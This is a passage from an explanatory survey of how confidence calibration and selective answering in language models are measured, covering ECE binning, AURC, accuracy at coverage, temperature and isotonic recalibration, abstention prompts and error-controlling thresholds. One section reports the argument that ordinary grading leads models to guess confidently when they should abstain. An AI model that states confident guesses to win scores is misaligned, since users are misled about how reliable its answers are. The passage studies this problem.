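| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.553 | 0.107 | 0.815 |

The training used only mathematics problems, so the improvement carried over to a very different kind of question. CalibSFT alone more than halved ECE but made the ranking worse than in the released model, which ECE alone does not show. One reason for caution is that the released Qwen3-8B also graded the TriviaQA answers. It had the reference answers, but its grading mistakes could still be related to the errors of the models it graded.

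Even after RLCR, the three most common confidence values made up an average of 66 percent of responses across eight benchmarks outside mathematics. That share was 10 percent when CalibSFT preceded RLCR.

REHEARSE is meant to improve a model's stated confidence without changing the model. The model first plays a game of 50 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, stating its confidence in each answer and gaining or losing points. At 90 percent confidence it gains 55 points if it is right and loses 87 if it is wrong, and at 99 percent it gains 60 or loses 187. The evaluator then puts a record of the game before each new question in the prompt and tells the model to think step by step. Fang and colleagues say this needs no labelled calibration set, although the game uses the correct answers to its 50 questions.

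Across four models and three benchmarks, average ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.130. The instruction to think step by step lowered it to 0.166 by itself, so the game accounted for a fairly small part of the improvement. Accuracy also rose, from 0.635 to 0.774, and an overconfident model becomes better calibrated if it gets more answers right while stating the same confidence. The most extreme case is Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 0.128 to 0.822 and ECE fell from 0.833 to 0.106.

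The TriviaQA results are easier to interpret because accuracy hardly changed. Average ECE over the four models fell from 0.177 to 0.118, so their confidences matched their accuracy more closely. The effect on ranking was mixed. AUROC rose from 0.579 to 0.661 for Gemma-3-27B but fell from 0.785 to 0.725 for gpt-oss-20B.

### A probe on activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is correct from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the question and answer. A common choice is logistic regression. If $h$ is the list of activations at one token in one layer, the probe's confidence is

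$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The evaluator fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on answers that already have correctness labels. The choice of layer matters as well.

A probe is trained on correctness labels, so its output estimates the probability that the model's answer is correct, and this estimate is often reasonably calibrated on questions similar to the training data. The probe can fail on other questions, for example if it has learned which quiz topics the model is good at and the new questions cover different topics. It also learns the grader's mistakes, so it can look better than it is when the same grader labels the test answers.

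### Scores and probabilities

A confidence score can lie between 0 and 1 without being the probability that the answer is correct. Suppose a model is choosing between two names that start with different tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. Gabriel and Wang's first-token score is then $1 - \log 2/\log 100$, or about 0.85. If one of the two names is right, the answer has only a 50 percent chance of being correct. The score is higher because the formula divides the entropy of two equally likely tokens, $\log 2$, by the entropy of a hundred equally likely tokens, $\log 100$.

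The score still ranks answers correctly if those with two candidates, which score 0.85, are right more often than those with ten, which score 0.50. An evaluator can then use it to compute accuracy at coverage. But ECE and the Brier score would treat 0.85 as a prediction that 85 percent of the two-candidate answers are right, and the score isn't a prediction of accuracy. Tian and colleagues therefore reported entropy's area under the accuracy-coverage curve and left its ECE and Brier score blank.

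The same caution applies to the geometric mean and to agreement among samples, which can rank answers well despite a high ECE.

Ties are a separate problem that affects ranking. If 1,000 answers share eleven agreement values, the average group has about 91 answers, and the group at 1.0 can be much larger when the questions are easy. Stated confidences also produce large groups. Confidence can't rank the answers within a group, so if an evaluator wants to keep the top 20 percent of answers and 40 percent are tied for the highest confidence, the result depends on how the program breaks ties.

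### Post-hoc calibration

*Post-hoc calibration* means fitting a map from raw confidences to better calibrated ones without changing the model or its answers. The evaluator needs a separate set of graded answers with confidences. Two of the common maps work with the log-odds of the confidence, $s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$:

$$\text{temperature scaling: } \sigma(s/T), \qquad \text{Platt scaling: } \sigma(as+b).$$

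Temperature scaling and Platt scaling can behave quite differently, although some papers treat them as one method. A temperature $T$ above 1 pulls every confidence towards 0.5. With $T=2$, the ten-answer example's highest confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.81, its lowest rises from 0.25 to 0.37, and the mean falls from 0.64 to 0.59. No positive temperature can move a confidence from one side of 0.5 to the other. If a model's confidence is 0.80 and it is right 30 percent of the time, temperature scaling can't lower that confidence below 0.5, but Platt scaling can because of the constant $b$.

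Temperature scaling does not change confidences of exactly 0 or 1. This may be why it did not help one of Tian and colleagues' methods, which estimated ChatGPT's probability of "True" from samples. ECE on TruthfulQA was 0.470 before scaling and 0.471 after. Probabilities estimated from samples are often exactly 0 or 1, and scaling cannot lower the confidence of a wrong answer that has a confidence of 1.

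*Isotonic regression* doesn't assume a particular formula. It looks for the values that best fit the labels, on condition that a higher raw confidence never gets a lower value. One way to compute them is to sort the answers by confidence and merge neighbouring groups whenever the more confident group has lower accuracy. Applied to the ten answers, this gives:

| Answers | Raw confidence | New confidence |
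|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0.95, 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 0.85, 0.75, 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 6, 7, 8 | 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 9, 10 | 0.35, 0.25 | 0.00 |

Each new confidence equals the accuracy of its group, so calibration looks perfect, but only because the map was fitted to the same labels. Two right answers are poor evidence that every future answer with a confidence above 0.90 will be right. The graded answers used for fitting therefore have to be separate from the test answers, and isotonic regression usually needs more fitting answers than a map with one or two parameters.

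With enough data, recalibration can greatly reduce ECE. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) used a validation set to fit isotonic regression to Qwen3-8B's stated confidence on PopQA, which reduced ECE from 0.618 to 0.029. The model answered only 22.6 percent of the questions correctly without looking anything up, so its stated confidence was far too high. Temperature scaling probably couldn't have fixed this, because if all the raw confidences were above 0.5, it would have kept them above 0.5, at least 0.27 higher than the accuracy.

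The new confidences could have an ECE of 0.029 without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, since giving every answer a confidence of 0.226 would also produce an ECE near zero. A better test is whether they improve decisions. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the model could answer immediately or retrieve documents first. Retrieval made it more accurate but reduced the reward for a right answer. Giving the model the calibrated confidence raised its average reward from 0.283 to 0.293, a much smaller change than the one in ECE.

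A map that works on one set of questions may fail on another. Wang and colleagues found that, after RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, an easier set of mathematics problems, but its mean confidence was only about 10 points lower. A map fitted on MATH-500 would probably leave the model overconfident on MinervaMath. Valentin and colleagues address such differences with *multicalibration*, which adjusts confidences so that they are calibrated within many groups of inputs, which may overlap.

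### Which adjustments change the order

Temperature scaling of the final confidence keeps the order of the answers, and so does Platt scaling when $a$ is positive. Accuracy at coverage and AUROC therefore stay the same, while ECE and the Brier score can change a lot. Platt scaling reverses the order if $a$ is negative, which can happen when the more confident answers in the fitting data were less accurate.

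Isotonic regression never puts a less confident answer above a more confident one, but it can create ties. In the ten-answer example, it turns ten distinct confidences into four. Answer 3, which is wrong, used to rank above answers 4 and 5, which are correct. All three are now tied, so accuracy at coverage can depend on how the evaluator breaks the tie.

Adjustments that use more than the confidence itself can change how answers rank. Suppose a model is more overconfident about sport than about film, and each topic is adjusted separately. If 0.80 on a sport question becomes 0.55 and 0.70 on a film question becomes 0.65, the film answer now ranks higher. Valentin and colleagues also combine several confidence scores with logistic regression, and the combined score can rank answers differently from every score that went into it.

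A temperature can also act at an earlier stage, on the *logits*, which are the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. This can reorder answers, because the new probability of a token depends on all the tokens it competed with. Consider two one-token answers:

| | Probability of the answer | Competing tokens | Probability at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.65 | 35 tokens at 0.01 each | 0.19 |
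| Answer B | 0.60 | 1 token at 0.40 | 0.55 |

Setting $T=2$ takes the square root of every token's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The 35 unlikely tokens gain a lot of probability, so answer A falls from first place to second in confidence. Both answers are still the most probable token at their position, so greedy generation would produce the same text. Applying a temperature to the final confidences of 0.65 and 0.60 instead would have kept A ahead.

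The probability of "True" is an exception because it depends only on the difference between two logits. Dividing both by the same temperature has the same effect as scaling the final confidence, so the order stays the same.

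## Accuracy at a fixed coverage

Accuracy at coverage uses the confidences only to decide which answers to keep. To compute acc@q, an evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident, keeps the top q percent, and takes the share of those that are right. If $k$ answers remain, the result is

$$A_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i,$$

where answer 1 is the most confident. In the ten-answer example, acc@50 keeps answers 1 to 5. Four of them are right, so acc@50 is 4/5 = 0.80, compared with a base accuracy of 0.50.

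*Coverage at accuracy*, or cov@p, fixes the accuracy instead. It is the largest share of most-confident answers whose accuracy still reaches p percent. The evaluator computes the accuracy at every possible cut and takes the last one that is high enough:

| Answers kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

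Here cov@75 is 50 percent. Accuracy doesn't fall steadily as coverage grows. It is only 0.67 for the top three answers because answer 3 is wrong, but the next two answers are right and raise it to 0.80. A program that stopped at the first cut with accuracy below 75 percent would report a coverage of 20 percent. Liu and colleagues require accuracy to exceed p, not just reach it, which would change cov@80 in this example from 50 percent to 20 percent.

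Both metrics come from selective classification. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines *selective risk* as the error rate among accepted predictions, so acc@q is one minus the selective risk at coverage q.

Their experiments with image classifiers show how much the ranking can matter. They compared two confidence scores for the same classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At 60 percent coverage, the error rate was 10 percent with one score and more than 20 percent with the other.

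### What the number depends on

Suppose the base accuracy is $a$ and the evaluator keeps a fraction $q$ of the answers. If the confidences are random, the kept answers are a random sample, so their expected accuracy is $a$. The best possible ranking puts every right answer above every wrong one. The kept answers are then all right if $q$ is at most $a$. If $q$ is larger, the $aN$ right answers have to share the $qN$ places with wrong ones. The maximum is therefore

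$$\min\left(1, \frac{a}{q}\right).$$

A model that answers 30 percent of TruthfulQA questions correctly can't score above 0.60 at 50 percent coverage, however well its confidences rank its answers. A model with a base accuracy of 0.85 scores 0.85 on average even if its confidences are random, which is higher than the 0.80 in the ten-answer example.

Accuracy at coverage therefore mixes what a model knows with how well it ranks its answers. If $R$ is the share of all right answers that survive the cut, then

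$$\text{acc@}q = \frac{aR}{q}.$$

In the example, four of the five right answers are kept, so accuracy at 50% coverage is 0.50 × 0.80 / 0.50 = 0.80. A model can improve its score by getting more answers right, which raises $a$, or by ranking right answers above wrong ones more often, which raises $R$.

Reporting the base accuracy next to acc@q lets readers tell these apart. In the example, the gain over random confidence is 0.30, which is 60 percent of the largest possible gain of 0.50. For the model with random confidence and a base accuracy of 0.85, the expected percentage is zero.

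Adjusting the confidences without changing their order leaves acc@q unchanged. Liu and colleagues report the same acc@50 on TriviaQA before and after temperature scaling, even though they applied the temperature to the logits, which can change that order.

### The area under the risk-coverage curve

Accuracy at one coverage gives a single point on the *risk-coverage curve*, which plots the error rate among kept answers against coverage. AURC is the area under this curve. For $N$ answers with distinct confidences, it is the mean error rate over all cuts:

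$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1 - A_k).$$

The ten answers have an AURC of 0.286. Some papers plot accuracy instead of error and call the area under that curve AUC, which is 0.714 here. This AUC is easy to confuse with AUROC, which is 0.80 for the same answers.

AURC weights errors very unevenly, because a confident wrong answer counts at almost every cut. A wrong answer in position $i$ adds

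$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=i}^{N}\frac{1}{k}$$

to the area. Answer 3 adds 0.143, which is half of the total, while answer 10 adds only 0.010. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, also express AURC as a reweighted error rate, and prove that their estimates from finite samples converge to the value for the whole population.

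Like acc@q, AURC depends on base accuracy, as *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out. With random confidences, its expected value is simply the overall error rate. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, tried to remove this dependence by subtracting the smallest area that any ranking of the same answers could achieve. The difference is the *excess AURC*. For a large sample with error rate $r$, the smallest area is approximately

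$$r + (1-r)\ln(1-r).$$

This approximation gives 0.153, but ten answers are too few for it to be accurate. The exact smallest possible area is 0.177, so the excess AURC is 0.286 − 0.177 = 0.109.

Excess AURC still depends on base accuracy, although Geifman and colleagues wanted a measure that allows meaningful comparisons across problems. Suppose a second model gets nine out of ten answers right and has random confidences. Its expected AURC is 0.10 and its smallest possible AURC is 0.01, so its expected excess is 0.09. This is better than the 0.109 in the ten-answer example, even though the second model's confidences are useless and those in the example are fairly informative. Bad ranking adds little to AURC when a model makes few errors. Dividing the excess by its expected value under random confidence would correct for this, giving 0 for a perfect ranking, 0.34 for the ten-answer example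 and 1 for the second model.

### The choice of coverage

There is no natural value for q. A medical service might answer only when it is very sure, while a quiz app could answer almost everything, and the same confidence score may not be best for both. Suppose another score, applied to the same ten answers, puts wrong answer 3 first, then the five right answers, then the other four wrong ones:

| Score | acc@20 | acc@50 | acc@60 | AUROC | AURC |
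|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Alternative | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.41 |

The two scores have the same accuracy at 50 percent coverage and the same AUROC. The original is much better for someone who keeps two answers, and the alternative is better for someone who keeps six. The original has the better AURC because AURC heavily penalises the alternative's error at the top of the ranking. Averaging over all coverages still involves a choice about which errors matter most.

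The target in cov@p is just as arbitrary. Liu and colleagues set it at 60 percent accuracy for TriviaQA, 40 percent for TruthfulQA and 90 percent for SciQ, a set of science questions. Different targets make sense when base accuracies differ so much, but they make coverages incomparable across benchmarks. On TriviaQA, the calibration method they propose slightly lowered acc@50 but raised cov@60 from 11 to 20 percent, so whether it improved the filtering depends on the metric. A small change in the target can also change coverage sharply. In the ten-answer example, raising the target from 80 to 81 percent cuts coverage from 50 to 20 percent.

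### Ties and small samples

Ties at the cut can change acc@q a lot. Suppose the model in the example gave only three confidence values: 0.9 for answers 1 and 2, 0.7 for answers 3 to 7, and 0.4 for the rest. To keep five answers, the evaluator has to pick three from the middle group, which contains two right answers and three wrong ones. Acc@50 can be 0.40, 0.60 or 0.80, depending on which three the evaluator picks.

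One solution is to report the average over all possible picks. If $m$ answers lie above the tied group, $c$ of them right, and the group has $t$ answers, $s$ of them right, the average accuracy for $k$ kept answers is

$$\frac{c + (k-m)\,s/t}{k}.$$

In this case it is (2 + 3 × 2/5) / 5 = 0.64. Another solution is to report accuracy only at coverages that a threshold can produce, here 20, 70 and 100 percent. An evaluator shouldn't let the sorting program break ties, because it may keep the order of the data file. If that file lists right answers first, the score will be too high.

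AURC has the same problem, and two existing implementations handled it badly. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reports that code by Geifman and colleagues treated tied answers as separate steps on the curve, which added considerable noise when many confidences were exactly 0 or 1. Code by Corbière and colleagues let the error rate drop to zero below the lowest coverage a threshold could reach. This rewarded confidence scores that tied many answers at the top. The paper's revised version adds a step only where the confidence changes, and extends the last error rate to zero coverage.

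Large groups of tied scores occur on TriviaQA. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tests *semantic entropy*, which sorts sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the meanings. For the model Qwen3-4B, a substantial share of questions had a semantic entropy of about zero, because all the samples meant the same thing. This group contained both right and wrong answers. A threshold on semantic entropy has to accept or reject tied answers together, so it can't bring the error rate below the rate within this top group.

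Sampling error is the other practical problem, since acc@q uses only part of the test set. For $k$ kept answers with accuracy $A$, the standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{k}}.$$

If a TruthfulQA test split has 420 questions, acc@50 uses 210 answers. At an accuracy of 0.3, the standard error is about 0.03, so a 95 percent interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.36. At 10 percent coverage, only 42 answers remain and the standard error rises to 0.07. Many of the reported differences between methods on TruthfulQA are probably too small to distinguish from noise at this sample size. Comparing two methods on the same questions can reduce the noise, because their kept answers overlap. An evaluator can estimate the uncertainty of the difference by resampling the questions many times and recomputing both scores each time.

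### When the model chooses the coverage

With acc@q, the evaluator fixes the coverage. If a model can instead answer "I don't know", its coverage depends on how often it abstains, so the evaluator has to compare models on both coverage and error rate. It isn't obvious, for example, whether a 10 percent error rate at 40 percent coverage is better than a 20 percent error rate at 90 percent coverage. The evaluator also can't tell whether the withheld answers would have been right.

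Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary grading discourages abstention. If a correct answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than abstaining. A model tuned to do well on such benchmarks should therefore learn to guess.

Accuracy at coverage weakens this incentive to guess but doesn't reward abstaining. A low-confidence guess that falls below the cut doesn't affect acc@50. If the model in the example replaced answers 6 to 10 with "I don't know", its acc@50 would still be 0.80, but its base accuracy would fall from 0.50 to 0.40 because answer 8 was right.

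*I-CALM* (Zong, Li et al., 2026) tries to encourage abstention through the prompt alone. The prompt asks for the model's confidence, states the points for each outcome, and adds five general principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p-(1-p)$ points on average, which exceeds the 0.4 for abstaining only if $p$ is above 0.7. After each abstention, the model must still give its best guess, so the evaluator can see whether it withheld a right or a wrong answer.

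Zong and colleagues added the parts of the prompt in stages. The first stage asks for confidence and announces only the payoffs for right and wrong answers, although the model may already abstain. The second adds the reward for abstaining, and full I-CALM adds the principles. These are the error rates among the answers that five models gave on TriviaQA, with coverage in brackets for the first two stages:

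| Model | Plain question | Confidence and payoffs | With reward for abstaining | Full I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.145 | 0.140 (0.982) | 0.139 (0.963) | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.148 | 0.156 (0.983) | 0.155 (0.977) | 0.156 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.434 | 0.287 (0.995) | 0.284 (0.977) | 0.280 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.078 | 0.082 (0.988) | 0.083 (0.989) | 0.080 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.593 | 0.488 (0.893) | 0.481 (0.877) | 0.463 |

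Under full I-CALM, coverage ranged from 0.835 to 0.981 across the five models.

Zong and colleagues emphasise the large drops in error rate for Llama, from 0.434 to 0.280, and Qwen, from 0.593 to 0.463. Abstention can't explain most of the change for Llama, because its error rate had fallen to 0.287 in the first stage, when it still answered 99.5 percent of the questions. The share of all questions it answered correctly also rose, from at most 57 percent to 71 percent, and withholding answers can only lower that share. The longer prompt must have changed what the model wrote or made its answers easier to grade. For Qwen, the same share rose from at most 41 percent to 46 percent.

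The later stages better test whether rewards and principles make models abstain when they should. Qwen's error rate fell by 0.025 from the first stage to full I-CALM, more than the uncertainty in the two rates. The other four models' error rates changed by 0.007 or less. Most of these models rarely abstained on TriviaQA, so their error rates had little room to change. Still, under I-CALM, Qwen withheld its wrong answers at a rate 18 percentage points higher than its right ones, and for Gemini the difference was 7 points.

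A fair comparison between a model's own abstentions and a confidence threshold set by the evaluator requires equal coverage. Zong and colleagues made this comparison on PopQA. Under I-CALM, which lets the model decide when to abstain, GPT-5 mini answered 56 percent of the questions with an error rate of 0.355. When the model stated its confidence instead and the evaluator kept the same share of its most confident answers, the error rate was 0.323. I-CALM had the lower error rate for Llama (0.515 against 0.571), and the two methods were nearly equal for Gemini. Letting the model decide therefore had no consistent advantage over sorting its answers by confidence.

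The models also did not respond to the payoffs as they would if they were maximising their expected score. With 100 points for a right answer and a loss of 1 for a wrong one, a model that did so would answer whenever its chance of being right was above about 1 percent. With 1 point for a right answer and a loss of 100, it would need a chance above about 99 percent. Yet on PopQA, GPT-5 mini's error rate among given answers was 0.445 in the first case and 0.425 in the second. A reward of 40 points for abstaining had a much larger effect, reducing the error rate to 0.285, but the model still gave many answers when abstaining would have earned more points.

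These results don't settle whether Kalai and colleagues are right, because their argument concerns the incentives that shape a model during development. A model that learned to guess under one scoring rule may not change much when it is given a different one in a prompt.

### Setting a threshold to control errors

A system that answers questions one at a time can't sort them and keep the top half. It needs a fixed threshold, which an evaluator can choose on a *calibration set* of graded answers. The simplest choice is the lowest threshold that meets the error target on that set. For a target of 25 percent, the ten-answer example gives a threshold of 0.70, with one error among the five accepted answers. But five answers are weak evidence about future ones, and searching through many thresholds makes it more likely that one meets the target by luck.

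Geifman and El-Yaniv use an upper bound on the error rate instead of the observed rate. If $w$ of the $m$ accepted calibration answers are wrong, the bound $b$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{w}\binom{m}{j}b^j(1-b)^{m-j} = \delta.$$

For a threshold chosen in advance, the true error rate exceeds the bound $b$ with probability less than $\delta$. If all $m$ accepted answers are correct, the equation for $b$ becomes $(1-b)^m = \delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the two correct answers at the top of the example guarantee only that the error rate is below 78 percent. A bound of 1 percent requires 299 accepted answers with no errors. The algorithm finds a threshold by binary search and divides $\delta$ by the number of search steps because it tries several thresholds.

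Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their system on CIFAR-10, a set of small images that the classifier labelled with about 94 percent accuracy. For a target error rate of 1 percent and $\delta = 0.001$, the system accepted 79 percent of the test images and got 0.9 percent of those wrong.

Strict error targets are harder to reach on obscure factual questions. Zong and colleagues applied a similar bound to GPT-5 mini's stated confidence on PopQA, using a fifth of the questions for calibration. With the first-stage prompt and a target error rate of 30 percent, the system accepted 43 percent of the remaining answers, and 24 percent of those were wrong. No threshold qualified for a target of 10 percent, so the system rejected every answer. The full I-CALM prompt didn't help here. At a target of 20 percent, the system accepted 16 percent of answers with it, compared with 20 percent for the first-stage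 prompt and 25 percent for the second.

The bound is cautious, which lowers coverage. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, accept a weaker guarantee in return for more answers. They start from conformal risk control, a general method for keeping an average loss below a target. Its standard guarantee requires that a stricter threshold never increase the loss on any example. For a target error rate $\alpha$, Lin and Dong give each accepted answer a loss of $1-\alpha$ if it is wrong and $-\alpha$ if it is right, and each rejected answer a loss of zero. The average loss is zero or less exactly when the error rate among accepted answers is at most $\alpha$. But a stricter threshold can reject a right answer, which raises its loss from $-\alpha$ to zero, so the standard guarantee doesn't apply.

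Their method therefore requires the chosen threshold and all stricter ones to meet the target on the calibration set, with a small safety margin. Ignoring the margin, a 25 percent target would allow only two of the ten answers, because the top three have an error rate of 33 percent. The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it holds as the calibration set grows without limit but not for any particular size. In tests on two other question-answering benchmarks with a 15 percent target, the average error rates were 14.3 and 13.8 percent. The method kept about 6 and 7 percentage points more answers than one that used a cautious upper bound.

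None of these methods can make up for a poor confidence score. Phillips and colleagues tuned thresholds for the model Ministral 8B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, and found that entropy-based scores missed strict error targets by a wide margin. Too many wrong answers had some of the highest confidence scores, so even a very strict threshold left a high error rate. Adding a probe brought the error rates closer to the targets.

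The guarantees also assume that future questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. Suppose an evaluator sets a threshold on TriviaQA so that 10 percent of accepted answers are wrong. If half of the accepted answers in use concern popular misconceptions, and 40 percent of those are wrong while the rest keep the 10 percent error rate, the overall error rate is 25 percent. Even without such a shift, the guarantee covers only the average error rate over accepted answers, as judged by the calibration set's grader. A model with an overall error rate of 10 percent could be wrong in 2 percent of its accepted answers about film and 30 percent of those about medicine.

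## Expected calibration error

Unlike accuracy at coverage, ECE uses the values of the confidences and compares them with how often the answers are right. If $C$ is the confidence in an answer and $Y$ is its correctness label, Wang and colleagues define it as

$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|P(Y=1 \mid C) - C|\,\big].$$

Here $P(Y=1 \mid C)$ is the accuracy of answers with confidence $C$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over every answer the model might give. If answers with a confidence of 0.90 are right 70 percent of the time, each contributes a gap of 0.20 to the average.

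A test set doesn't show this accuracy directly. Many confidence values occur only once, and the accuracy of a single answer is either 0 or 1. Evaluators therefore group answers with similar confidence into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ and estimate

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in a bin, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their mean confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, trace this formula to papers by Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues in 2015 and Guo and colleagues in 2017.

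### The ten answers in five bins

Five bins of equal width give the following result for the ten-answer example:

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4, 5, 6 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 7, 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 9, 10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
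| 0 to 0.2 | none | | | | 0 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.14.

A *reliability diagram* plots the same bins, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. In the example, the point at 0.50 is on the diagonal, the point at 0.70 is just below it, and the points at 0.90 and 0.30 are far below. Tian and colleagues draw bars instead, with darker bars for bins that contain more answers. The shading is useful because a large gap in a nearly empty bin hardly affects ECE.

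The diagram also shows the direction of each gap, which ECE leaves out by taking absolute values. A model can have an ECE of 0.14 because its confidence is 14 points too high or 14 points too low, and only the first suggests hallucination. The signed, weighted gaps always add up to mean confidence minus base accuracy, here 0.64 − 0.50 = 0.14. This equals the ECE because none of the five bins is underconfident.

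### How the bins change the result

The same ten answers can have quite different ECEs:

| Bins | ECE |
|---|---|
| One bin | 0.14 |
| Two bins of five answers | 0.14 |
| Five bins of equal width | 0.14 |
| Five bins of two answers | 0.17 |
| Ten bins of equal width, boundary values in the lower bin | 0.31 |
| Ten bins of equal width, boundary values in the upper bin | 0.39 |
| One answer per bin | 0.39 |

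Splitting a bin can raise ECE or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. In the top bin of the five-bin version, answers 1 and 2 are right, with confidences of 0.95 and 0.90, and answer 3 is wrong, with a confidence of 0.85. Together, the three answers have a gap of 0.23 and contribute 0.07 to ECE. In separate bins, their gaps are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85, and they contribute 0.10.

The two versions with ten equal bins differ only in where they put confidences of exactly 0.90 and 0.70. This matters for stated confidences because models often give round numbers. If a model gives a confidence of 90 percent for a third of its answers, the program's rule for boundary values determines which bin they all go into. Papers rarely mention that rule. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense criticize ECE more generally for depending on binning choices that researchers seldom justify.

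Liu and colleagues use ten bins of equal width. *Equal-count* bins, also called equal-mass bins, each contain the same number of answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses ten equal-count bins on seven tasks, including TriviaQA with and without supporting text. The choice of bins matters most when confidences cluster. For example, stated confidences are mostly high, so the lower equal-width bins would have very little weight. Equal-count bins would divide the crowded upper range more finely. However, they may have to separate answers with the same confidence, and then the result can depend on the order of answers in the data file.

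*Smooth ECE*, which Błasiok and Nakkiran proposed in 2024, avoids hard boundaries between bins. At each confidence value, it averages the differences between label and confidence, giving the most weight to answers with nearly the same confidence. An answer at 0.90 then affects the estimate on both sides of 0.90. As with bins, a weighting that is too wide averages away real gaps, and one that is too narrow follows the noise in individual labels.

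### Noise in small test sets

Coarse bins can hide miscalibration. Suppose answers with confidence 0.85 are right 95 percent of the time, answers with confidence 0.95 are right 85 percent of the time, and the two groups are equally common. Each group has a gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy, but a bin that contains both has a mean confidence and an accuracy of 0.90, so its gap is zero.

Small bins cause the opposite error, because even a perfectly calibrated model gets some gaps by chance. If a bin has $n$ answers with confidence $p$, its accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and the average absolute gap is about 0.8 times that. ECE can't average these gaps out, since it counts a chance excess of right answers and a chance shortage as errors alike. For confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1 over ten equal bins, a perfectly calibrated model with $N$ test questions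 has an expected ECE of about

$$0.32\sqrt{\frac{10}{N}}.$$

If a perfectly calibrated model's confidences are spread evenly over ten bins, its ECE still averages about 0.01 on 10,000 questions, 0.03 on 1,000 and 0.05 on 420, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance. Liu and colleagues tested on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 420 from TruthfulQA, so the same model could have a higher ECE on TruthfulQA only because the test set is smaller. The effect is weaker when the confidences fill fewer bins or are close to 0 or 1.

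Ten answers are far too few to judge calibration from ECE. Even if the ten confidences in the example were perfectly calibrated, so that an answer at 0.95, for instance, had a 95 percent chance of being right, the expected ECE would be 0.21 with five equal bins and 0.36 with one answer per bin. The observed values are 0.14 and 0.39, and neither is good evidence that the model is miscalibrated.

An evaluator can do the same calculation for a real test set by simulation. They keep the recorded confidences, randomly label each answer correct or incorrect, with its confidence as the probability of being correct, and compute ECE. They then repeat the labeling and computation many times. If the observed ECE falls well within the simulated range, the data are consistent with perfect calibration.

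The *bootstrap*, the resampling of questions described for accuracy at coverage, can also put an interval around ECE. Each draw takes $N$ questions with replacement, and the middle 95 percent of the recomputed ECE values form the interval. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), a study of automated marking, uses 1,000 draws and resamples students rather than individual answers, because answers by the same student are related. A study with several answers to each TriviaQA question should resample questions for the same reason.

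*Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports such intervals for confidences that models state before and after solving a problem. On mathematics, the AUROC for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose clearly, from 0.500 ± 0.092 before solving to 0.791 ± 0.085 afterwards. The gains on factual recall were modest and would be hard to confirm with intervals this wide.

The bootstrap shows the spread of ECE but increases its upward bias, since each resample adds noise to the noise already in the test set. For a perfectly calibrated model, resampled ECEs are about 40 percent higher on average than the original estimate. They are also almost never exactly zero, so an interval that excludes zero doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated.

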